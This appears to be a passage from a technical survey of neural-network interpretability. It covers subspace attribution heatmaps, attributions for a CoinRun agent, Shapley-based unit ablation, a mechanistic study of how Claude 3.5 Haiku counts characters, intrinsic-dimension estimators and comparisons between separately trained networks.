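To test the heatmaps, Chormai and colleagues removed patches from each image, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A lower result means a faster fall and a better heatmap. For DRSA, each of the four heatmaps selected its own patches, and the researchers removed all of them. These are the results for one version of VGG16 with LRP, averaged over 50 classes:

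| Source of the heatmaps | One direction | Four subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.28 | 4.07 |
| Activations only | 7.92 | 3.20 |
| Activations and context vectors (PRCA or DRSA) | 5.36 | 2.81 |

The ordinary heatmap, which uses the whole layer, scored 5.97. A single PRCA direction did slightly better, perhaps because it leaves out negative evidence that hides weaker positive evidence. PRCA beat the ordinary heatmap in only two of the six combinations of network and attribution method, but it beat the other ways of choosing one direction in all six. DRSA beat the activations-only version in five and tied in the sixth.

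The test for DRSA gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight different places, so it provides little evidence of whether DRSA can separate two cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a zebra's stripes and outline.

A more practical test used the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found on pictures of cartons. One of DRSA's four subspaces responded to the watermark, and its score ranked a random watermarked picture above a random unmarked one about 91% of the time. The best of four clusters from SpRAy reached 84%. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of crates, envelopes and similar objects lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the score for "carton" recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8, but it requires someone to make such pictures first.

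PRCA may also help counter the heatmap manipulation described by Dombrowski and colleagues. For 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers, the part of the manipulated heatmap that came through the first PRCA direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the false target. Adding more directions made the target reappear, so this is not yet a reliable defence.

In a later application, *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to imitate large ones on a few classes. The small networks had to reproduce only the subspace that mattered for a large network's choice between its two most likely classes. They were more accurate than networks trained with earlier methods that match hidden layers, and their heatmaps were closer to the large networks' heatmaps. This suggests that the subspaces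 contain much of what the large networks need for those classes, although the training method had other improvements.

### What a game-playing agent saw

In 2020, researchers used hidden-layer attributions to explain individual mistakes by an agent playing CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to avoid enemies and saws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The agent saw one frame at a time, had no memory, and predicted its chance of reaching the coin. It couldn't memorise a route because the game generates every level at random.

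The researchers used Integrated Gradients to attribute the predicted chance of success to a middle layer with 32 channels (pattern detectors). They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the 32 scores at each position to a few. This method describes each list of scores as a sum of a few recurring patterns, without subtraction. Because the scores can be negative, they treated the positive and negative parts as separate lists.

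Most of the resulting components corresponded to kinds of object, including saws, coins and enemies moving left. Each was close to a single channel, so individual channels in this network nearly represented individual objects. Applying the same reduction to the activations gave less useful components because, like PCA, it can pick directions that don't affect the output.

The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it, and the agent, which could not remember the saw, moved too far right in mid-air and hit it. The attributions also exposed errors that did no harm. The predicted chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time the prediction dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure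 for a saw.

These are hand-picked cases, but the researchers also tested two components by editing the network. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one component, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels lost to each kind of object.

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
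| Saw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The edits had large and specific effects. The rise in the last column makes sense because enemies can turn round. But when the researchers made saws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32% of levels to them. The edited agent lost far fewer, so it must have had ways of detecting saws that the component did not capture.

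Components like these do not appear in every network. When the researchers trained the agent on only 100 fixed levels, it completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, and most of its components had no clear meaning. Some responded to background objects, apparently because the agent had memorised how long each level took. The researchers judged the components by eye and regarded this result as illustrative.

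### Disabling units in combination

We can also measure a unit's contribution by disabling it. Disabling units one at a time has the same weakness as removing features one at a time. If two neurons follow an OR rule and both are active, disabling either one doesn't change the output, so both would look useless.

Cutting one connection can also do more damage than removing a group that includes it. In a small network that played Space Invaders, cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Removing the whole neuron, including that connection and ten others, made almost no difference. One of the ten was harmful, and the neuron's connection to itself had evidently been counteracting it.

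Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA) treats a network's units as players in a cooperative game. The value $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are active, and each unit's score is its Shapley value. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends MSA to outputs with many parts. For example, if a network produces an image, each unit gets a score for every pixel.

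The first experiments used small networks for handwritten digits, each with 200 hidden neurons, some trained with a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced the accuracy of the penalized networks to chance, while networks trained without a penalty still classified about half of the digits correctly. The penalty had made these networks rely on a few neurons. The networks also used similar sets of neurons to classify digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

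The largest model Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral-8x7B, an older open language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight blocks called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

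In the first six layers, mostly the same experts were important for all the tasks. In later layers, the important experts were similar for tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction, but differed between arithmetic, languages and capitals. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, whereas removing the other seven in that layer made little difference.

The researchers then checked the arithmetic scores on a different set of school maths problems, on which the model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Without the top 40, the model solved none of the problems. The scores therefore carried over to new problems, but only roughly. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy, while removing the lowest five reduced it by 4%.

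MSA can also produce a map in which each point is a unit instead of an input. Dixit and colleagues scored 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces and clustered them by the pixels they affected. K-means and DBSCAN did not give useful groups, so the researchers linked filters with correlated scores and looked for densely connected groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned a smile with visible teeth into one with closed lips. But removing the eye and teeth groups together left a dark smear around the eyes.

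A cluster on this map shows a division of labour within the network, not which inputs the network treats alike. The scores also depend on what replaces a disabled unit, just as input attributions depend on the baseline. Setting a neuron to zero can put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Dixit and colleagues also point out that MSA shows what a unit contributes but not how.

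### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, went further and traced the steps the model uses to predict when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens as numbers, with no indication of how many characters each one has. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

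The researchers trained a second network to describe Haiku's activations as sums of a few directions from a list of ten million. Papers on this technique call these directions features, but we call them detectors to avoid confusion with parts of the input. An attribution graph shows how much each active detector contributed to the others and to the output.

In the main example, the lines were up to 50 characters wide, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten more, including its space and full stop. The graph showed detectors for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one. Together, they activated detectors for the distance to the edge, which combined with a detector for the planned word to predict a line break.

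Gurnee and colleagues first tried to do without the graph by training simple classifiers to read quantities from the activations, but they looked for the wrong quantities. The graph wasn't enough by itself either, because dozens of detectors seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers ran them on text wrapped at many different widths.

Ten detectors tracked the position in the line. One responded at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and the next at about 45 to 65. This overlap suggested that the detectors were approximating a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the points formed a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one.

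A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any activation very large. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be very close together or stretch over a very large range. The model's curve is the sum of nearly straight pieces from several attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens.

### Comparing two curves

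The curve also makes comparison with the line width easy. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, then copies most from the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query. The line-break token at the end of each line carries that line's width, which lies on a second curve. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other before comparing them.

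A circle shows why this works. Put the count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$. If the head rotates the count forward by $\omega\delta$, the inner product is

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k-i-\delta)\bigr),$$

which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to $ik$. That just keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the edge.

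The first boundary head studied responded almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one head is not enough to tell these distances apart. The model uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, such a boundary ranked a place where the line ended above one where it continued. Some of the errors come from the model's guesses about the next word.

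### Testing the mechanism

This describes only where the information is, so Gurnee and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether the model uses it.

They first erased the six-dimensional subspace of the counting curve in one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else.

Next, they changed the count in the "aluminum" example without changing the text. At the last two tokens in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

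For the third test, the researchers predicted a new failure. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the string "@@" in files that record changes to code, where it marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. The researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" example, keeping the line length the same. The heads shifted some of their attention to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 two-character strings tested in the same places, most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mainly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

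This is much stronger evidence than a cluster of similar heatmaps, because the researchers used the proposed mechanism to find an input that would break it. But they tested the substitutions and the 180 strings on only one short text. Gurnee and colleagues also leave some steps unexplained, such as how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. They consider the study proof that such structures exist and say the field still lacks a general way to find them.

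### Other models and other quantities

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models. In the models that predicted line breaks well, the average activations formed a smooth curve, and three components captured at least 94% of the variance. The GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of the line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, even though it is smaller than the largest GPT-2, so training data may matter more than size.

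This is only a partial replication, because T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters. The number of characters used then determines the number remaining, so the curve could represent either. T-Tech also did not intervene on the activations.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether three open models represent other ordered quantities in the same way. For table column and bracket nesting depth, one component captured over 90% of the variation between averages. Code indentation needed two or three components, and number size needed four or five, with no clear order. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads rearranged the averages for indentation while keeping them in order, much as in Haiku, but the heads that rearranged the averages for number size scrambled their order.

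The result for brackets is weaker than it appears. In the model shown, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 had almost the same direction. One component can then capture most of the variation by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets", without counting them. Bassi and Tomar also tested only whether changing the subspace stopped a simple classifier from reading the quantity, not whether it changed what the model wrote.

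A model can represent a quantity without using it correctly. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters that counted well up to a point and then failed. When the models gave wrong answers, a linear readout could still recover the right count from their activations. The average activations for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts, which may have made high counts too hard for the models to tell apart.

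## What it means for strategies to lie near a low-dimensional manifold

The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku bends through six directions, but one number, the character count, locates any point on it. A strategy map similarly assumes that nearly all of a network's attribution vectors, each with $d$ scores, lie close to a set whose intrinsic dimension $k$ is much smaller than $d$. "Close" is relative to the overall spread of the points. If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 3, three coordinates are enough to approximate all 1,000 scores.

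The claim that strategies lie near a low-dimensional manifold concerns one network, one attribution method and one collection of inputs, and changing any of these can make it false. It is separate from claims about the data manifold or about collections of networks. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms for largely unrelated ideas. In that paper, a manifold is the cloud of hidden activations for one class, and "learning strategies" are ways training rearranges these clouds.

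### Clusters, bands and pieces

Sets with a low intrinsic dimension can have different shapes. Suppose a classifier of horse photographs uses two features, a copyright tag and the horse's shape. If every attribution vector is close to (0.8, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.8), the vectors form two tight clusters, and knowing an input's cluster is enough to know its approximate attribution vector. This suggests that the network relies mainly on one feature or the other for each input, with few cases in between.

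If the tags range from bold to barely visible, the vectors may instead lie along the line between those two points. One coordinate then gives the balance between tag and shape, and any boundary between a "tag strategy" and a "shape strategy" is arbitrary.

A third possibility is a union of pieces. Photographs with only a tag could have vectors $(a, 0)$ and photographs with only a shape $(0, b)$, with $a$ and $b$ varying between photographs. The vectors then lie on two lines that meet at the origin. This suggests two strategies that the network uses with varying strength.

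Two lines that meet at an angle are not strictly a manifold, because the set does not look flat where they meet. Mackey and colleagues call such a set a stratified manifold and use it to describe hidden activations. If each activation is a sum of a few concepts from a long list, with positive weights, the activations form flat pieces that meet along their edges. In a small network whose true structure they knew, they estimated the set's local directions from each activation's nearest neighbours. The estimates were noisy because some neighbours belonged to other pieces. An attribution map with several pieces would have the same problem near where the pieces meet.

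No single number distinguishes these shapes. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (2022) and *MOUNTAINEER* (2024) therefore summarise attribution vectors as a graph, using the Mapper algorithm. Mapper sorts the inputs into overlapping ranges of some quantity, such as the network's output, clusters the vectors within each range, and links clusters that share inputs. A band becomes a chain, a branching set becomes a fork, and well-separated clusters become disconnected parts. The graph depends on the width of the ranges and the clustering method.

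### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is $10^2/(64+1+1)\approx1.5$, because the points vary in three directions but one accounts for most of the variance. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues, because a tiny extra eigenvalue hardly changes it.

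The participation ratio measures how many straight directions the points occupy, which can exceed the intrinsic dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, even though a single angle specifies each point.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN that gives 1 for the circle. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points lie on a set of intrinsic dimension $m$ and are evenly spread at the scale of these distances. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere within distance $r_2$. The part of that region within distance $r_2/t$ makes up a fraction $t^{-m}$ of its volume, so

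$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>t\right)=t^{-m}.$$

On a curve, half of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a surface a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand do. To estimate $m$, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios of the second distance to the first, plot the negative logarithm of the share of points with a larger ratio against the logarithm of the ratio, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01.

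The two measures can disagree in either direction:

| Set of attribution vectors | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| A circle | 2 | 1 |
| 100 lines through the origin, one along each feature's axis | 100 | About 1 |
| Two small clusters far apart, each spread evenly in ten directions | About 1 | About 10 |

The second row is a union of pieces in which the network uses one feature at a time. Each piece is simple, but together they occupy 100 directions. In the last row, the distance between the clusters accounts for most of the variance, while the nearest neighbours are always in the same cluster. Reporting both measures is therefore more informative than choosing one. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* that intrinsic dimension has no unique definition.

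### Noise, sample size and scale

Random error in the attributions raises the participation ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the true nonzero eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. If estimation error adds a variance of 0.01 to every feature, the total variance doubles from 10 to 20, while the sum of squared eigenvalues hardly changes. The participation ratio rises from 1.5 to about 6.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, removes this kind of error by splitting the data behind each estimate into two halves and computing the covariance between the two resulting estimates. The errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average. This would be easy to do for Shapley values from permutation sampling, by computing each vector twice with separate random orders.

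Having few inputs pushes the participation ratio down. For $P$ inputs, if every feature is in the table, an approximation from Chun and colleagues becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

If the true value is 50, the estimate is about 33 with 100 inputs and about 48 with 1,000. The approximation assumes that $P$ and the true value are large and that the vectors have similar lengths. Chun and colleagues also derive a correction that doesn't assume similar lengths. Without a correction, a set of attributions can look low-dimensional simply because there are only a few dozen of them.

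TwoNN has a different problem, because its estimate depends on how far apart neighbours are. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, each with 784 pixels, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images, and it would have been higher for the full set.

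A plateau doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. Facco and colleagues found that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of data with sharp edges, while Hadfield found that it underestimates the dimension of artificial data. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes a method based on ratios of neighbour distances, which needs only their average behaviour and not their exact distribution. For strategy maps, comparing two estimates from the same number of inputs is probably safer than relying on either one alone.

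### Low dimension from the arithmetic and the data

Some reduction in dimension comes from the attribution method itself. Shapley values add up to the output minus the baseline output, so all inputs with the same output satisfy

$$\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_d=c$$

for the same constant $c$. This equation describes a hyperplane, which has $d-1$ dimensions. Losing one dimension out of 1,000 hardly matters, but with two features it leaves only a line. In the horse example, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) both add up to 0.9. Every other photograph with the same output has to lie on the line through these two points, however the network works. A straight band on a map of two features is therefore no discovery if the outputs are equal.

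The data can reduce the dimension much more. If $m$ coordinates determine each input, they also determine its attribution vector. The attribution vectors then have intrinsic dimension at most $m$, as long as the scores change smoothly with the input.

In the photographs taken around a car, for example, only the camera angle varies. For these photographs, the attribution vectors of any smooth network must therefore lie along a closed curve (or collapse to a point), even if the network is untrained. The curve can still bend through many directions, so the attributions can have a higher participation ratio than the pixels.

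A simple rule can also have high-dimensional attributions. Suppose a linear model adds up 1,000 features that vary independently and equally. Each feature's Shapley value is its deviation from its average, so the attribution vectors vary in all 1,000 dimensions. But the model's gradient is the same for every input, so the set of gradients has dimension zero. The dimension of a network's attributions therefore depends on the attribution method, and is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

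### Functions of a few combinations

A network has low-dimensional gradients if its output depends on the input only through a few weighted sums. We can write this as

$$f(x)=g(Ux),$$

where $U$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. By the chain rule, $\nabla f(x)=U^\top\nabla g(Ux)$. Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the $k$ rows of $U$ and lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace that they span.

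*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains how to look for this subspace by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging the resulting matrices over the data. The eigenvectors of the average with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which small changes to the inputs affect the output most. If $f(x)=g(Ux)$ holds exactly, at most $k$ eigenvalues are nonzero.

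Shapley values need not lie in this subspace. Take $f(x)=(x_1+x_2)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the two features, so $k=1$. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=x_1(x_1+x_2),\qquad \phi_2=x_2(x_1+x_2).$$

| Input | Output | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, 4) | (4, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

All the gradients lie on one line, but the Shapley values don't. The network receives only the sum of the first two inputs, so it treats them identically. Their Shapley values differ because they depend on how much each input contributed to that sum. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values here.

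Theory gives some reason to expect networks to find a small set of useful combinations. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) analyse networks that learn to classify data whose underlying space has few dimensions. They show that optimal learning in wide networks includes finding a suitable low-dimensional space to project the data onto. Their analysis assumes that the network adapts to the full distribution of the data rather than to a limited training set.

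Such a projection may also be curved, in which case $f(x)=g(u(x))$, where $u$ is nonlinear and returns $k$ numbers. The gradient at each input still lies in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, but this subspace can change from one input to the next, so all the gradients together may span many more than $k$ dimensions.

This differs from the property that Bordt and colleagues measured, which is how much of each attribution lies in the data manifold's tangent directions. If every gradient points in the same direction, perpendicular to the data manifold, the set of gradients has the lowest possible dimension but no alignment with the manifold. High accuracy doesn't ensure alignment either. Bordt and colleagues constructed a task on which a classifier makes no errors, although almost half of its gradients lie within the tangent space and almost half are perpendicular to it.

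### Networks made of flat pieces

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(0,z)$, so each neuron is either off or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) uses this to rewrite a trained network as an exact list of linear models, one for each region of input space. The paper's smallest example has two inputs and six hidden neurons, and divides the input space into 22 regions.

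The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region, so it takes only finitely many values. A finite set of points has intrinsic dimension zero, so strictly speaking, the gradients never form a curve or a surface.

A curve can still be a good description at a coarser scale. For example, the function that gives a point's distance from the origin in the plane has a gradient that always has length 1 and points away from the origin, so its gradients form a circle. A ReLU network can approximate this function with twelve flat pieces arranged like slices of a pie. The network's gradient then takes only twelve values, evenly spaced around the circle. These values resemble a circle at a coarse scale, and their participation ratio is 2, but at a fine scale they are isolated points. If 1,200 inputs are spread evenly, about 100 share each gradient, so each gradient's two nearest neighbours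 are at distance zero and TwoNN cannot compute the ratio of those distances.

This close-up structure is rarely visible in larger networks. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that there are far too many regions to list when inputs are the size of images. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the gradient generally differs between most of them. Sudjianto and colleagues found that many regions contain only one training example when a network has more neurons than it needs. Almost every input then has its own gradient, and the gradients look like a continuous cloud.

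Sudjianto and colleagues simplify such networks by merging neighbouring regions with similar linear models. The merged regions are closer to what might be called strategies. The number of regions left depends on both the network and the similarity threshold chosen for merging.

The argument about finitely many values doesn't apply to Shapley values, which usually vary continuously with the input. It also doesn't apply to networks whose neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU.

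### Four clusters from one rule

The most important objection to reading strategies from the shape of a map needs only a linear model with two features. Let

$$f(x)=2x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and suppose the data form four equally large clusters around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average input is (0, 0), so the Shapley values are $(2x_1,\,0.5x_2)$.

| Centre of the input cluster | Output | Shapley values | Gradient |
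|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 | (2, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −1.5 | (−2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | −2.5 | (−2, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

The model applies the same rule to every input, and the four clear clusters in the map all come from gaps in the data. Each cluster has a simple, correct description. In the second cluster, for example, the first feature counts strongly for a high output and the second feature counts weakly against it. If the data filled the square evenly, the attributions would fill a rectangle without forming clusters.

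Repeating the analysis with new samples or other clustering settings would not reveal the problem, because the clusters are real and stable. The low dimension would not be informative either, because the inputs have the same shape.

An attribution map therefore has to be compared with a map of the inputs. The attributions do contain some information about the model here. The two inputs vary equally, so their participation ratio is 2. The attributions have variances of 4 and 0.25, so their ratio is only 1.12, which reflects how much more the first feature matters to the model than the second. If the weights were (2, 0), the four input clusters would merge into two in the attribution map, showing that the model treats some different inputs alike.

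The participation ratio of the inputs, unlike that of the attributions, depends on the units of each feature, so one should put the input features on a common scale first. If the attributions then have about the same dimension as the inputs, the network may have added nothing. If their dimension is clearly lower, the network probably ignores or combines some of the ways the inputs vary.

### Counting rules instead of clusters

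Clusters of inputs do sometimes follow different rules. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) generated data in four clusters and gave each its own random linear rule. A map of these data could show four clusters, much like the map for a single rule.

The method distinguishes the two cases by testing predictions. It first fits hundreds of simple models, each of which approximates the original model near one input. It then builds a small set of these models, adding at each step the one that most improves the set's coverage or accuracy. On the artificial data, it recovered rules close to the four true ones and matched most test points to the right rule. For the function $2x_1+0.5x_2$, a rule fitted in any cluster would predict the outputs in all the others, so one rule would be enough.

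The researchers tested the method on twelve datasets, with neural networks and other models. On many of the datasets, five simple models reproduced the original model's outputs about as well as 500 did. This is better evidence for a few recurring rules than a plot with five separate clusters, because the simple models have to predict outputs for inputs the researchers did not use to find them.

The number of rules still depends on how much error one accepts. For a network trained on US census records, a single linear model predicted the outputs for new people more accurately than the full sets of local models, although its error was within the chosen limit for only about 60% of people. This may be because the researchers matched each new person to a local model using the most similar person in the training data, which doesn't always give the right model.

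### Few direct measurements

Researchers have often plotted attribution vectors in two dimensions, but few have measured the dimension of the whole set. One of the closest results comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which studied CaffeNet, an early image classifier. For each image, the researchers found the smallest change that altered the predicted class. This change is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so it gives the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive there. The researchers scaled these changes to the same length and examined how many independent directions the set occupied.

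For a linear classifier with two classes, all of these vectors would lie on one line. For CaffeNet, far fewer directions accounted for most of the variation than for random vectors. The subspace also carried over to new images. A random change of a fixed size altered the classification of about 10% of images, while a random change of the same size from the subspace of the 100 leading directions altered the classification of nearly 38% of a new set of images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) later explained this kind of result theoretically, using gradients at the images themselves.

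This is good evidence that the classifier's sensitive directions are related across images, but weaker evidence that training produced the low dimension, because random vectors are an easy standard to beat. Photographs are themselves far from random, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a fairer comparison would include them. The leading direction of a set of attributions can even come directly from the images. In *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), it showed the watermark on the test images even for networks trained without watermarks.

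A more convincing measurement would estimate the dimension of the attributions and the inputs with the same method and the same number of examples, then repeat the comparison at several sample sizes. It would also show how much of the result comes from estimation error. Until such measurements are common, the claim that strategies lie near a low-dimensional manifold is best treated as a hypothesis to test for each network.

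### What follows from a low dimension

If the claim holds for a network, a few coordinates or typical examples can summarise thousands of attribution vectors. Seppäläinen and colleagues reduced 500 local explanations of a particle-physics classifier to four linear rules. The rules agreed with known physics, for example that wider sprays of particles tend to come from gluons rather than quarks.

A low dimension also makes interpolation possible. If two inputs lie at 0.2 and 0.6 along a band, an input at 0.4 should have scores in between. This works only along the band and where there are enough inputs. For example, if the band is a circle, the average of two opposite points is the centre, which is far from every attribution vector.

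Unusual inputs are also easier to find. If an input's attribution vector lies far from the set, the network used that input's features in an unfamiliar way. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest a similar check, which flags an input if none of the selected rules predicts its output well or if its rule differs from the one for similar inputs. Neither check identifies what is wrong, and both would miss a familiar mistake, such as reliance on a common copyright tag.

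A network whose strategies lie near a low-dimensional manifold can still have many mechanisms. For example, several attention heads together produce Haiku's counting curve. Different mechanisms can also correspond to the same point, as the AND and OR rules do when both features are present.

The coordinates need not mean anything to a person. If $a$ and $b$ locate every input on a surface, so do $a+b$ and $a-b$. Geometry alone doesn't favor either pair, even if $a$ is the weight on the tag and $b$ is the weight on the shape. To name an axis, someone has to examine inputs along it and test what changes.

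Finally, the map covers only the kinds of variation present in the sample. Suppose every X-ray in a collection carries the same hospital marker, which adds 5 to a linear model's score. With the average X-ray as the baseline, the marker's attribution is zero for every image, so it doesn't affect the map or its dimension. An X-ray from a hospital without the marker would score 5 lower, and its attribution vector would lie far from all the others. No one could have predicted this from the earlier map.

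## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same strategies

A strategy map describes a single trained network. The same network, retrained from different starting weights, might reach the same accuracy but have a different map. Researchers have compared training runs by their predictions, hidden activations, weights and attributions. How similar the networks look depends on which of these they compare.

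### Measuring the distance between two networks

Mao and colleagues, who placed 151,407 CIFAR-10 networks in prediction space, compared predictions. For image $i$, one network gives class $c$ the probability $p^{(i)}_c$ and another gives it $q^{(i)}_c$. The Bhattacharyya distance between the networks, averaged over $N$ images, is

$$d(p,q)=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p^{(i)}_c\,q^{(i)}_c}.$$

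The inner sum is 1 if the two predictions for an image are identical and falls as they diverge. With one image and two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.51 apart, and each is 0.11 from the uniform prediction (0.5, 0.5).

No ordinary map can show these three distances. In the researchers' embedding, the squared distance between two points equals $d$, so the undecided network should be 0.33 from each of the others, and those two should be 0.71 apart. On an ordinary map, two points that are each 0.33 from a third can be at most 0.66 apart. The embedding, intensive principal component analysis, solves this by allowing axes with negative eigenvalues, along which squared differences count as negative. We can then put the two confident networks at −0.36 and 0.36 on an ordinary axis and the undecided one halfway between them, but 0.13 away along a negative axis. Its squared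 distance from each is $0.36^2-0.13^2\approx0.11$, as required.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the second most important axis was negative, so some networks look far apart in the plots even though their predictions are nearly the same.

### One manifold for many architectures

The collection included fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Mao and colleagues trained them with three optimisers, various learning rates and batch sizes, and ten sets of starting weights. Three coordinates still explained 76% of the stress. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three coordinates explained 84%.

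This is less surprising given that most of the points are snapshots of unfinished networks. Nearly every network starts close to the point where all classes are equally likely, and every network that trains well ends close to the right answers for the training images. For one convolutional architecture, the researchers built a new embedding from four reference points: the common start, the right answers, and two averages of partly trained networks. It preserved the distances about as well as the original embedding. The researchers suggest that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

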